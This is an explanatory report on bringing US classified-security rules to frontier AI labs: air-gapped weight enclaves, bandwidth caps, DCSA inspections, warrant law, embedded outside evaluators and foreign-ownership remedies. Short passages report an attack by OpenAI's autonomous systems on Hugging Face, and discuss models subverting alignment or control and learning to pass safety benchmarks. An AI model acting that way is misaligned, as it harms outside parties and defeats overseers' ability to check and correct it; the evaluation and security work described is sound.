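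The draft's main use case is a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. The task force expects such a lab to earn more from what its best model discovers internally than from selling access to it. This assumption makes the network design possible, because customers could not reach the protected models from outside. Everything that touches those models sits on an "air-gapped" network, one with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network may link several offices and data centers, but traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

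The air-gapped network contains smaller zones called weight enclaves. Any job that reads the weights directly, such as training, fine-tuning or running the model, runs in an enclave. An enclave runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, and researchers cannot write and run code in it interactively. Experiments designed by the models run outside the enclave, on confined machines with few privileges. This setup is meant to keep research fast while giving very little software access to the weights.

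The draft's rules for buildings borrow from ICD 705. Each area with network access to protected information becomes a "Red Zone" with SCIF-style walls, alarms and signal shielding. The draft bans wireless equipment in these areas and allows windows only where safety codes require them. At least two people must enter together, through a pair of interlocking doors, and only those in the highest of the company's five staff tiers may go in without an escort.

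The draft is stricter than government requirements in some ways. An ordinary SCIF needs protected cabling only for unencrypted traffic that leaves the perimeter, but the draft requires it for all traffic from a weight enclave. It also requires racks in the enclave to have their own shielding. However, a lab can choose which parts of ICD 705 to adopt, depending on whether it fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of algorithms.

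Other requirements depend on products that do not exist yet. AI chips would have to shield their memory from the rest of the server, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for this. Chipmakers need years to change a design, so labs would have to request changes well before they buy. The government could supply some of what is missing, because it has access to stronger encryption devices than private companies can normally buy and to a program of trusted chip suppliers open only to its contractors.

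### The company as its own accrediting official

The SL5 draft's largest departure from ICD 705 is that the lab's chief security officer or site security manager takes the place of the government's accrediting official. This removes the need for a government sponsor, which a lab with no state secrets to protect might never find. It also lets a lab adopt strict security without giving federal inspectors a right of entry.

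Self-certification removes much of the independence that gives SCIF accreditation its value. Under the government's rules, the site security manager reports to the accrediting official and a third person must approve any waiver, but the draft would allow the site security manager to be the accrediting official. A chief security officer also answers to executives who may lose money for every week a new cluster sits idle. The task force lists the value of self-certification among its open questions. Other agencies would not have to accept the result, so a lab could not move SCI into a hall that only its own staff had approved.

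A lab could instead hire an independent assessor. FedRAMP, the federal cloud program, accredits private firms to assess cloud services, and DISA uses their assessments. An assessor paid by the lab has an incentive to please it, but also risks losing its accreditation. An SL5 assessment would first require a finished standard.

### How a bandwidth cap works

Model weights are much larger than most useful outputs, so the SL5 draft puts a physical speed limit on data leaving each weight enclave. Even if an attacker defeats every other safeguard, the hardware cannot send the weights out quickly. The draft does not specify the speed, and the task force lists the right threshold as an open question. The figures below are illustrative.

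Model weights that occupy 2 terabytes contain 16 trillion bits. A thief using the whole of a link capped at 10 megabits a second, without interruption, would need 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days, to copy them.

| Illustrative cap | Time to send 2 terabytes | Time to send 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
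| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1,000 megabits a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |

The last column matters because a thief might shrink the file first, for example by storing each number less precisely. But a thief who used the whole link would be easy to notice. If monitors caught any transfer using more than 1 percent of a 10-megabit link, stealing 2 terabytes unnoticed would take about five years. The full link could carry roughly 200,000 words of plain text a second, far more than a research team could read.

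The cap does little to protect small secrets. A 10-kilobyte description of a new training method would cross the 10-megabit-per-second link in less than a hundredth of a second. The cap also depends on the model being much larger than the outputs the lab needs, and the draft calls for other controls where it is not.

A cap of this kind would seriously hinder distributed training, in which several data centers train one model together. Each site processes part of the data, and the sites then combine their gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model's weights. Each weight has one gradient, so a full, uncompressed set is about as large as the model. At 10 megabits a second, a single 2-terabyte exchange would take 18.5 days. Even one exchange a day would need an average of about 185 megabits a second. The cap does not apply inside a single enclave, where chips can exchange data at full speed.

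The draft therefore confines each enclave to one facility and forbids direct network links between enclaves, so staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted physical media. The task force speculates that sites could work within these limits by each running reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on their own and exchanging gradients by courier once a day.

Guo and Tomlinson explain that labs spread training across sites to get around the limits on power, cooling and space at any one location, and that Microsoft has laid dedicated fiber between distant data centers so that they can train together almost in real time. A lab that adopted weight enclaves would probably need one very large site instead of several medium ones. The task force is asking for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough, so it may relax this rule.

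### RAND's design for running finished models

Protecting a finished model is easier than protecting one in training, because the weights and software can stay fixed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that only run trained models (inference). The design divides each facility into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically pass data in only one direction. It also relies on mathematical proofs that the most sensitive components behave as specified.

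RAND concluded that such facilities could be built today with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The new conclusion covers inference but not training. The facilities would be less flexible, with limited connections, software that is hard to change and few people allowed inside. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use, and calls for detailed design and prototyping to begin.

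A working lab would find it hard to keep to a small, fixed set of software. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that leading labs can have codebases of up to billions of lines. Researchers constantly rewrite parts of that code. An accrediting official could inspect a RAND-style facility once and then check it periodically, much as with a SCIF, but a training cluster would need something closer to continuous supervision.

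### One enclave or the whole lab

An accredited enclave is a separate part of a company that officials have approved for protected work. Accrediting a whole lab would mean approving every place where it keeps valuable weights or methods, including its offices and the data centers that serve its customers. The Impact Levels and ICD 705 provide only for accrediting enclaves, but companies and agencies can easily blur the difference by calling an AI company "accredited".

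| | Accredited enclave | Accredited whole lab |
|---|---|---|
| What officials approve | One room, cloud service or cluster | Every site and network with valuable weights or methods |
| What they mainly protect | The government's information | The company's own models and research |
| Who must change how they work | Staff on the protected project | Most researchers and engineers |
| Sales to the public | Continue elsewhere under ordinary security | Conflict with an air gap unless officials allow an exception |

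In July 2026, CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to large labs, and Leidos, a defense contractor, announced a plan for an enclave. According to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026), CoreWeave would install its AI platform in data centers accredited as SCIFs, where intelligence and defense agencies would train and run models. Leidos would handle accreditation and secure design. The companies had not signed definitive agreements, and CoreWeave said the timing would depend on federal needs and budgets.

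CoreWeave has more than 1 gigawatt of computing capacity in operation, and The Next Web expects the classified share to be tiny. Its commercial customers include Anthropic, which has a multiyear deal, and Meta, which has committed $21 billion. A SCIF for intelligence agencies would not change the security of the chips those companies rent. To accredit Anthropic as a whole, the government would have to extend accreditation to CoreWeave's commercial data centers and those of any other company that rents computing capacity to Anthropic.

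The Pentagon's 2026 plan to train models on classified data would bring a lab's weights inside an enclave. Existing systems on classified networks can read secret documents to answer a question but do not learn from them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, relaying an *MIT Technology Review* report, describes accredited data centers where the Pentagon would combine a copy of a company's model with the Pentagon's data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials intend to test the approach first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

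As in the Navy example, the original weights would stay outside the accredited site. But the government would then have a strong reason to care about their security, because an attacker who stole them could search the model for weaknesses that the military version might share.

The SL5 draft would protect the original too, by drawing the boundary around the lab's most valuable models wherever the lab trains or runs them. The boundary could still leave out less capable models, the staff and servers that support them, and any model the lab wanted to sell over the internet.

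## What government inspectors may see and demand

A company that signs the security agreement for a facility clearance agrees to let federal inspectors in. The government's power under that agreement depends on who may enter, what they may examine, what the company must report without being asked, and what happens after a bad finding, all of which the NISPOM specifies for cleared contractors. Inspectors may go almost anywhere on the premises, but only to check how well the company protects classified information.

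### Entry and examination

Inspectors come from the agency that oversees the company's clearance, usually DCSA, which calls its inspections security reviews. DCSA decides how often to hold them and how much to cover. It usually gives notice but may arrive unannounced. Under the eCFR text, a review can extend to the company's employees and to "all areas and receptacles" under its control. Inspectors may look inside a cabinet that DCSA has not approved for classified documents, since an employee might have left one there, but a company representative must be present. They must try to avoid intruding on employees' personal belongings.

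When federal investigators are looking into a leak or a person's fitness for a clearance, the company must also let them interview employees in private during working hours and give them the employment, supervisory, security and insider-threat records it holds on the person under investigation.

Between visits, the company inspects itself at least once a year and keeps a written report until DCSA has finished its next review. Each year the senior management official (the chief executive in the Navy example) certifies in writing that the inspection took place and that the company has corrected any problems.

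An inspector who searches a drawer in a lab's commercial office is looking for misplaced classified information. The NISPOM gives inspectors no grounds to lower a lab's rating because its latest model is dangerous or works badly. The office that buys a product judges its quality under the contract. DCSA may also check how a company protects sensitive unclassified information, but only if a classified contract covers that information and DCSA has told the company how it will assess the protection.

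### Reports the company must make unasked

DCSA cannot watch thousands of sites between reviews, so it relies on companies to report:

- Adverse information about employees with clearances, even after they leave, though not rumor or innuendo. Courts have protected companies from defamation suits over reports that the rules require.
- Suspicious contacts, such as an attempt by anyone of any nationality to get classified information from an employee, or signs that a foreign intelligence service is targeting one.
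- Changes in the company, which include a possible bankruptcy as well as new owners or managers.
- Doubts about another contractor. Lead contractors and subcontractors must report signs that the other cannot protect classified information.
- Losses of classified information. The company starts an inquiry immediately, reports any confirmed loss or suspected compromise promptly, and later sends DCSA a final report that names whoever was responsible and describes any discipline.

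A cleared contractor must report to the FBI any actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage at any of its locations, and send DCSA a copy. The rule does not limit this duty to places that hold classified information. A cleared lab that suspected a foreign agent of trying to copy its commercial weights would therefore seem to have to send the FBI a written report, even though the weights are unclassified.

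The rules on hacking are narrower. A cleared defense contractor must immediately report any cyber incident on a system approved for classified work. The report must describe the method and include a sample of any malicious software the company has isolated. For other systems, the duty to report depends on the company's contracts. Pentagon staff can then ask for equipment and data to analyze, but the company only has to provide what they need to find out whether information created by or for the Pentagon left the network. If hackers stole model weights from a network that held no such information, the Pentagon could not use this rule to examine the servers.

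Employees can bypass the company by calling a federal hotline, which the rules describe as a way to report security irregularities without fear of reprisal. Companies must tell all staff about the hotlines, including those without clearances.

### Ratings and penalties

After a review, the agency rates the company superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. According to DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process*, 99 percent of facilities are in "general conformity", meaning that inspectors found no critical or systemic vulnerability and no serious security issue. General conformity guarantees at least a satisfactory rating. Under a scoring system set out in DCSA training slides, conforming companies start with 100 points and need at least 131 for a commendable rating and 151 for a superior one. They can earn points for management support, security awareness and work with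 other companies on security.

A 99 percent pass rate could mean that contractors are careful or that the standard is lenient. DCSA describes the review as collaborative and focused on solving problems, so inspectors may also help companies fix faults before they affect a rating. The rating does not show how well a facility would resist a capable spy, because inspectors look for rule violations, and a company could follow every rule and still lose its secrets.

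A company that fails an inspection badly can lose its clearance, though that rarely happens. The NISPOM has no schedule of fines. Individuals who deliberately mishandle secrets can go to prison, but the company's main risk is losing classified business. A lab that earned most of its money from public subscriptions could survive that loss.

### Training logs, safety evaluations and customer data

Suppose DCSA reviews the lab that adapted a model for the Navy. The rules would treat its records differently, depending on what each contains:

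| Record | Could inspectors read it? |
|---|---|
| Logs from adapting the model on Secret reports | Yes, to check that the lab has marked and protected them |
| Training logs for the commercial model | Only to look for Secret data that has leaked into them |
| Safety evaluations of the commercial model | Only to look for classified content, and not to judge the results |
| A cleared engineer's personnel and cybersecurity records | Yes, if officials are investigating the engineer |
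| Customers' conversations with the commercial model | Probably not without separate legal authority |

The second and third rows are open to dispute. "Areas and receptacles" describes rooms and cabinets better than computer networks, and it is unclear how far an inspector could search an unclassified server on the chance that it holds a secret. If the lab had reported a leak, the inspector would have a strong reason to look. Without such a report, a request to read months of training logs would look like an attempt to learn about the model. The lab could refuse and complain to ISOO, the program's oversight office, but it would risk its clearance by doing so.

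The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that provide communication or data-processing services to the public from giving the government the contents of customers' communications unless it has a warrant or an exception applies, such as consent. A lab's agreement with DCSA does not count as consent from its customers. Courts have not settled how the act applies to every kind of AI service.

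People who worry about the models themselves care most about safety evaluations, and a security review would add almost nothing to those. The Navy could demand evaluations of its own version by writing them into the contract, but it would have no similar claim on the lab's unreleased commercial models.

### Nuclear plants and chemical plants

Nuclear inspectors do examine whether the business itself is safe. A company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a commercial reactor, and the license sets conditions for operating it. The NRC stations resident inspectors at operating plants, which must give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to identification and safety checks. According to Mitch and colleagues, the NRC also collects performance figures and reports of unusual events, then sends more inspectors to plants with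 repeated or serious problems. It can fine an operator or change, suspend or revoke its license, and it publishes its enforcement actions.

A resident inspector at an AI lab, like those at nuclear reactors, could attend meetings, follow a training run and read safety evaluations as the staff produced them. The government would need a law to create such a post. It would also need limits for the inspector to check. A reactor's license sets such limits, including how much of the emergency cooling equipment must be in working order, but nobody has agreed on equivalent limits for a frontier model.

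Security regulation in the chemical industry was more flexible. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, the Department of Homeland Security regulated sites that held set quantities of dangerous chemicals. It set 18 outcomes, such as deterring theft and securing computer systems, and each site wrote its own plan for achieving them, subject to official review. A university laboratory, for example, could control access to one building instead of fencing its whole site as a factory might. AI labs also differ widely in their buildings and networks, so this approach might suit them better than a single set of detailed rules.

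However, the department went more than a decade without updating the program's cybersecurity guidance, and some sites found the standards irrelevant to them. When the program's legal authority expired in 2023, the government could no longer enforce the standards, even though more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a covered site. A clearance is less vulnerable to such a lapse because each company agrees to inspection, and the right to inspect lasts as long as the company wants classified work.

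### When nobody checks

Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security regimes, including the industrial security program, and found that companies often fell short when they assessed themselves:

- The health department relied mainly on self-assessment in the early years of its rules on medical records. When it began auditing a sample of organizations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.
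- The Pentagon let contractors attest to their own protection of sensitive unclassified data. A 2019 audit of a sample found missing multifactor authentication and poor handling of known vulnerabilities. The Pentagon has since required outside assessments for many contractors under CMMC.
- Payment-card companies rely partly on automated scans of merchants' networks. Researchers found that some scanners missed known flaws, so merchants could receive certificates with serious weaknesses unfixed.

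Inspection agencies also need enough staff. The health department's rules cover more than a million organizations, but its investigative staff fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 people at one point, while complaints and reported incidents rose. FedRAMP authorized new cloud services so slowly that some agencies used unauthorized ones.

These findings count against the SL5 draft's idea of letting a lab's own security chief accredit its buildings, but they are evidence about compliance and only indirectly about security. Mitch and colleagues could not establish which regimes best prevent theft or attack, because little data on regulated companies' security performance is public. A regime for AI would also have a different staffing problem. A few inspectors could visit every frontier lab in the country, but they would need to understand training clusters well enough to notice what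 the lab had left out.

### Agreeing to inspection and being forced to accept it

DCSA can enter without a warrant because the company has agreed to let it. A law requiring every frontier lab to admit inspectors would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes.

The Supreme Court set the general rule in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). A federal workplace-safety inspector asked to see the nonpublic areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho, and the owner refused because the inspector had no warrant. The Court held that the inspector needed one, even though Congress had authorized such visits. But it made these warrants easy to get. An inspector doesn't need evidence that a business has broken the law, only a reasonable, neutral plan for choosing which businesses to inspect.

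Some industries get less protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law on dismantling vehicles, and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search because the state closely regulated junkyards. For such an industry, the government may skip the warrant if it meets three conditions:

- It has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
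- Warrantless inspection is necessary for the regulation to work.
- The law gives owners fair notice of the inspections and limits their time, place and scope, so that inspectors can't do as they please.

A lab's lawyers would argue that frontier AI isn't closely regulated. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), which concerned police checks of hotel guest registers, the Court said it had placed only four industries in this group: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels. Frontier AI has a much shorter history of regulation than any of the four. The government could answer that the possible harm from AI is far greater, but the Court did not decide these cases on harm alone.

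A law on AI inspections would therefore be safer if it provided for warrants or let labs object to a neutral decision-maker before complying. Neither safeguard would make the program unworkable, because judges can issue warrants in advance when surprise matters, and the law could let regulators subpoena logs and evaluations without entering a building.

Inspection by agreement avoids most of this litigation, but the government can demand only what the company has agreed to. A contractor can also avoid inspection by ending its security agreement, whereas a reactor operator who objects to NRC inspectors has to close the reactor. The June 2026 executive order on early government access to new models, like inspection by agreement, relies on developers to volunteer.

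### What classification hides from outsiders

Classification limits who can check a lab's work. An outside evaluator who wanted to test the Navy's version of the model would need a clearance, a government-recognized reason for access and an approved place to work. The evaluator could not publish any classified results, so other researchers could not check them or repeat the tests. Journalists and the public would get little from the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts properly classified records.

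Executive Order 13526 prohibits officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and it lets people with authorized access challenge a classification they think is wrong. Outsiders can ask for a declassification review, but they have to describe the document well enough for officials to find it, which is difficult if they don't know it exists.

An engineer who believed that the classified model was unsafe could tell the Navy office or an inspector general. Contractors for intelligence agencies also have a set procedure for taking urgent concerns to the congressional intelligence committees. Giving classified details to a reporter, or to members of the lab's own safety team who had no clearance, could lead to prosecution. The engineer could report security lapses to the hotlines, but they were not set up for complaints that a well-guarded model might behave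 badly.

The more of a lab's work the government classifies, the less of it the public can examine. At present, outsiders can still test the original model even when a copy goes into a classified network. If clearance rules spread to privately funded research, as the NSA is reportedly considering for cryptography, outsiders would lose access to work they can now read and criticize.

### Private inspectors inside the labs

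In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside researchers examine the subjects that DCSA's inspectors do not. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Both companies had signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators.

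| | DCSA inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the company admits them | A clearance requires it | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary agreements |
| What they examine | Protection of classified information | Risks from the models and the company's safeguards | An agreed topic for each assessor |
| Who learns the findings | The company and its government customers | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions and possible delays |
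| Main cost of a bad finding | The clearance | Reputation | Reputation |

Earlier outside tests often came just before a model's release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argued in September that this was too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the recent attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That behavior arose much earlier in development, when nobody outside the company was looking. A model can also do damage while a company is using it internally, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring, which an evaluator cannot test from outside.

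Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions. On November 5, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. A DCSA review could not have raised this disagreement, because the NISPOM does not cover the subject.

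According to a second report published the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, although they cannot check METR's reasoning. An evaluator of a classified model might not be allowed to describe the gaps at all.

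The terms at OpenAI are tighter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team working inside the company for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the company's internal alignment evaluations, which test whether its models behave as intended.

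Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. DCSA's inspectors are in a stronger position here because a cleared contractor must arrange private interviews.

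The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program fell short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged on September 12. He also noted that no one had forced OpenAI to act. The arrangement is therefore fragile, because an assessor who is refused a document has no recourse to a regulator or court beyond what the agreement provides.

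Even with more access, inspectors may lack reliable ways to judge a model's safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and that a model that does well on a safety benchmark may simply have learned to pass it in training. She wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can debate it and work out standards. A DCSA inspector can work in private because the government long ago wrote the rules for storing classified material. An inspector of frontier models would be judging questions that researchers still dispute, and most of those researchers could not see the evidence if it were a trade secret or classified.

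## Foreign owners, directors and staff

Before DCSA issues a company a clearance, it looks at who might influence the company from abroad through shares, board seats, loans or large purchases. Depending on what it finds, the company may have to change who votes on its board. With rare exceptions, staff must be US citizens to see classified information, but frontier labs recruit heavily from other countries.

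### Foreign influence and how companies report it

The NISPOM defines a company as under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has used it, to direct the company's management or operations in a way that might expose classified information or harm the company's work on a classified contract. A foreign interest can be a government, a business or a person without US citizenship.

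No fixed percentage of foreign ownership puts a company under FOCI or rules out a clearance. DCSA weighs several factors, including the size of the stake, whether a foreign government owns it, whether the owner's country has a record of spying on the United States, and how sensitive the information the company would see is. A 10 percent stake held by an allied country's pension fund may therefore concern DCSA less than a smaller stake held by a government that steals technology.

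Companies report their foreign ties on Standard Form 328, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). It has nine yes-or-no questions:

| Question | When the company must answer yes |
|---|---|
| 1. Foreign owners | A foreign person holds 5 percent or more of any class of shares, directly or indirectly |
| 2. Foreign holdings | The company owns 10 percent or more of a foreign business |
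| 3. Directors and managers | A foreign person sits on the board or in management |
| 4. Control | A foreign person could control the choice of directors or managers, or any of the company's decisions |
| 5. Contracts | The company has any contract or arrangement with a foreign person |
| 6. Debts | The company owes money or other obligations to a foreign person |
| 7. Income | In the last fiscal year, 5 percent or more of revenue or net income came from one foreign person, or 15 percent or more from all of them together |
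| 8. Outside posts | Someone in management also works for or represents a foreign person |
| 9. Anything else | Other facts suggest that a foreign person could gain influence over the company |

The government estimates that the form takes 100 minutes on average, but a frontier lab would need much longer. Almost any lab would answer yes to question 5 because it has foreign customers, and probably to question 7. The company may summarize a large number of small dealings by country, but it must identify every foreign supplier for its government work and every foreign firm that provides services such as recruiting or accounting. Sponsoring a researcher's visa also counts as an arrangement under question 5. Companies must add up stakes from the same country, so a lab would have to report two funds from one Gulf state that hold 3 percent each.

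Jones explains in *FOCI and the SF-328* that a yes answer on the form does not end the application but leads DCSA to open a review, and that nobody at the applicant company may access classified material until the review ends favorably. The company can keep hiring in the meantime. The form's February 2026 revision keeps the nine questions and the thresholds for ownership and income.

### The remedies, from mildest to most severe

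A company that DCSA finds to be under FOCI can dispute the finding through the agency's appeal channels or accept measures to reduce the foreign influence. If the trouble comes from something other than ownership, the company might renegotiate a loan, find more American customers or physically separate the team that does classified work. For foreign shareholders, the eCFR text sets out five main remedies:

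| Remedy | When DCSA may accept it | What the foreign owner loses | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to elect a director and no right to a seat | Only access to classified information | Nobody, but the board must certify every year that the exclusion still works |
| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to a seat, but Americans control the company | Access to classified information and any say over its protection | At least one cleared outside director and a security committee |
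| Special security agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | The same, plus any majority on the board | Outside directors and a security committee |
| Proxy agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | Its votes and nearly all say in management | Proxy holders, who vote the owner's shares |
| Voting trust | The owner effectively controls the company | The same, plus legal title to the shares | Trustees, who hold and vote the shares |

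The biggest step is from the special security agreement to the proxy agreement. Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner keeps a direct voice in the business. BAE Systems, Inc., the American arm of a British weapons maker, has long operated under one. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the owner keeps little more than the profits. The agreement can let it veto a few decisions, such as a sale of the company's main assets, a merger or a bankruptcy filing. Proxy holders and trustees must all join the board, and they decide everything else, including commercial matters that involve no secrets. At a lab, they would decide which models to train and when to release them.

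The people who take over these powers are private citizens, but the government must approve trustees and proxy holders. Trustees, proxy holders and outside directors must be US citizens living in the United States, hold security clearances at the same level as the company's, and have had no earlier involvement with the company or its foreign owner.

A foreign owner may accept the harsher terms of a proxy agreement or voting trust because they open up more work to the company. A company under a special security agreement generally needs a "national interest determination" before it can see the most sensitive categories of information, which include Top Secret information, SCI and nuclear weapons data. DCSA must find that access serves the country's interests, and the agency that controls the category, such as the Director of National Intelligence for SCI, must agree. Companies under a proxy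 agreement or voting trust don't need this determination. Nor do companies under a security control agreement, because Americans already control them.

Every remedy except the board resolution also requires a government security committee, which is a permanent committee of the company's own board. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, and any company officers on the board who hold clearances. The committee oversees the protection of classified information, and its chair must agree before management can replace the facility security officer. DCSA meets the committee at least once a year. The company must also write a plan to keep non-citizen employees and visitors away from information they are not allowed to see, with measures such as special badges, escorts and separate work areas.

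In exceptional cases, DCSA can give a company that refuses all these remedies a limited clearance for a single contract, if the agency buying the work says that access is essential. A company owned or controlled by a foreign government cannot get this clearance if it needs access to the most sensitive categories of classified information.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) separately reviews foreign takeovers and some smaller investments, whether or not the American company holds a clearance. When a foreign buyer tries to acquire a cleared company, CFIUS and DCSA conduct parallel reviews. The company must notify DCSA as soon as negotiations start and propose a remedy. If the company and DCSA cannot agree on terms, DCSA can recommend a full CFIUS investigation.

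### A lab with two foreign investors and a foreign director

Suppose the lab that wants the Navy's Secret contract raises more money before it applies. A Gulf state's sovereign wealth fund now holds 8 percent of the voting shares, and a Japanese technology company holds 11 percent. The Japanese company's investment agreement lets it name one of the lab's nine directors, and it has chosen one of its executives, a Japanese citizen. The Gulf fund has no right to name a director. Americans hold the other 81 percent.

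The lab must answer yes to question 1 for both investors. It must also answer yes to question 3 because of the director, and to question 8 because of the director's job in Japan. The right to name a director requires a yes to question 4, and the investment agreements require a yes to question 5. If the Gulf state also buys a large share of the lab's services, question 7 may apply.

DCSA would probably require a security control agreement. A board resolution is normally enough only when the foreign owner has no right to a board seat, and the Japanese company has that right. A special security agreement is meant for foreign owners that effectively control the company, and neither investor is close to having that control. The Gulf fund's government ownership would draw scrutiny, but because the fund holds 8 percent and has no seat, a board resolution alongside the agreement could address it.

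The lab would add at least one cleared outside director and set up the security committee. The Japanese director could stay and vote on budgets, products and model releases, but could not see the Navy's information or sit on the committee. Neither investor would lose a vote. The agreement would not stop the director from learning about the lab's unreleased commercial models in ordinary board meetings, because those models are not classified.

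Small changes to the facts could change the result:

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| All the shareholders elect the foreign director, who has no tie to either investor | A board resolution for the investors and a formal exclusion of the director from classified information |
| The Gulf fund gains a veto over the choice of chief executive | The lab gives up the veto or accepts stricter terms |
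| The Gulf fund buys 60 percent | A special security agreement or a proxy agreement, with a CFIUS review of the purchase |

The remedy's main drawback for the lab would be delay. Fletcher's estimate that foreign influence adds between six months and a year would apply even though the foreign investors hold less than a fifth of the shares.

### Foreign money in real labs

The known foreign state money in frontier labs comes mainly from sovereign wealth funds and similar state-backed investors. OpenAI's October 2024 funding round included MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi. In December 2024, xAI named MGX and the sovereign funds of Qatar and Oman among its investors. Anthropic named Qatar's fund and Singapore's GIC as investors in September 2025. The companies' announcements did not give the size of each fund's stake, so they do not show whether any fund passed the 5 percent threshold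 on the form.

The best-documented foreign stake belongs to a private company, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) put its share of OpenAI at about 11 percent in late December. Its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) describes three further planned payments of $10 billion each, the last on October 1, 2026, which would raise the share to about 13 percent and SoftBank's total investment to $64.6 billion.

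By the NISPOM's logic, SoftBank's stake could need a milder remedy than the smaller stake in the example. According to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026), the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, while Microsoft, the other of the two largest shareholders, does not. If SoftBank has no right to a seat either, a board resolution might be enough to cover its shares. DCSA would still examine SoftBank's contracts with OpenAI and the loans behind the investment, since an investor can have influence without a board seat.

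More information about AI companies' owners may come out if the companies go public. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had taken a first step toward selling shares to the public. Public companies must generally disclose who owns more than 5 percent of their shares, but smaller state holdings could remain undisclosed.

A lab without a clearance does not have to complete SF 328. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 safeguards that RAND lists for Security Levels 2 to 4 with five existing sets of security standards and guidance. One gap they found was that none of the five gave detailed instructions for vetting investors. A lab that wanted to examine its shareholders could use the questions on SF 328, but it would have to decide for itself which answers were acceptable.

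### Citizenship and the people who build the models

Contractors must make every effort to keep non-citizens, including permanent residents, out of jobs that may require access to classified information. Naturalized citizens can get clearances, and investigators look at their foreign ties as they would anyone else's.

The exception is a limited access authorization, which DCSA can grant when a non-citizen has unusual skills that a particular government contract urgently needs and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. A senior official at the agency that awarded the contract must approve the authorization. It can cover Confidential or Secret information only if the government may release that information to the person's home country. It never covers Top Secret or intelligence information, or data on nuclear weapons. Non-citizens also cannot get the temporary clearances that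 let some citizens start work before their investigations finish.

A Canadian engineer at the lab might qualify for the Navy project if the reports concerned only engine maintenance and the Navy could share them with Canada, but could not work on reports that contained intelligence. An engineer from China almost certainly could not work on either kind. Both could keep improving the original commercial model, but the person who best understood a training method might be unable to fix it inside the classified room.

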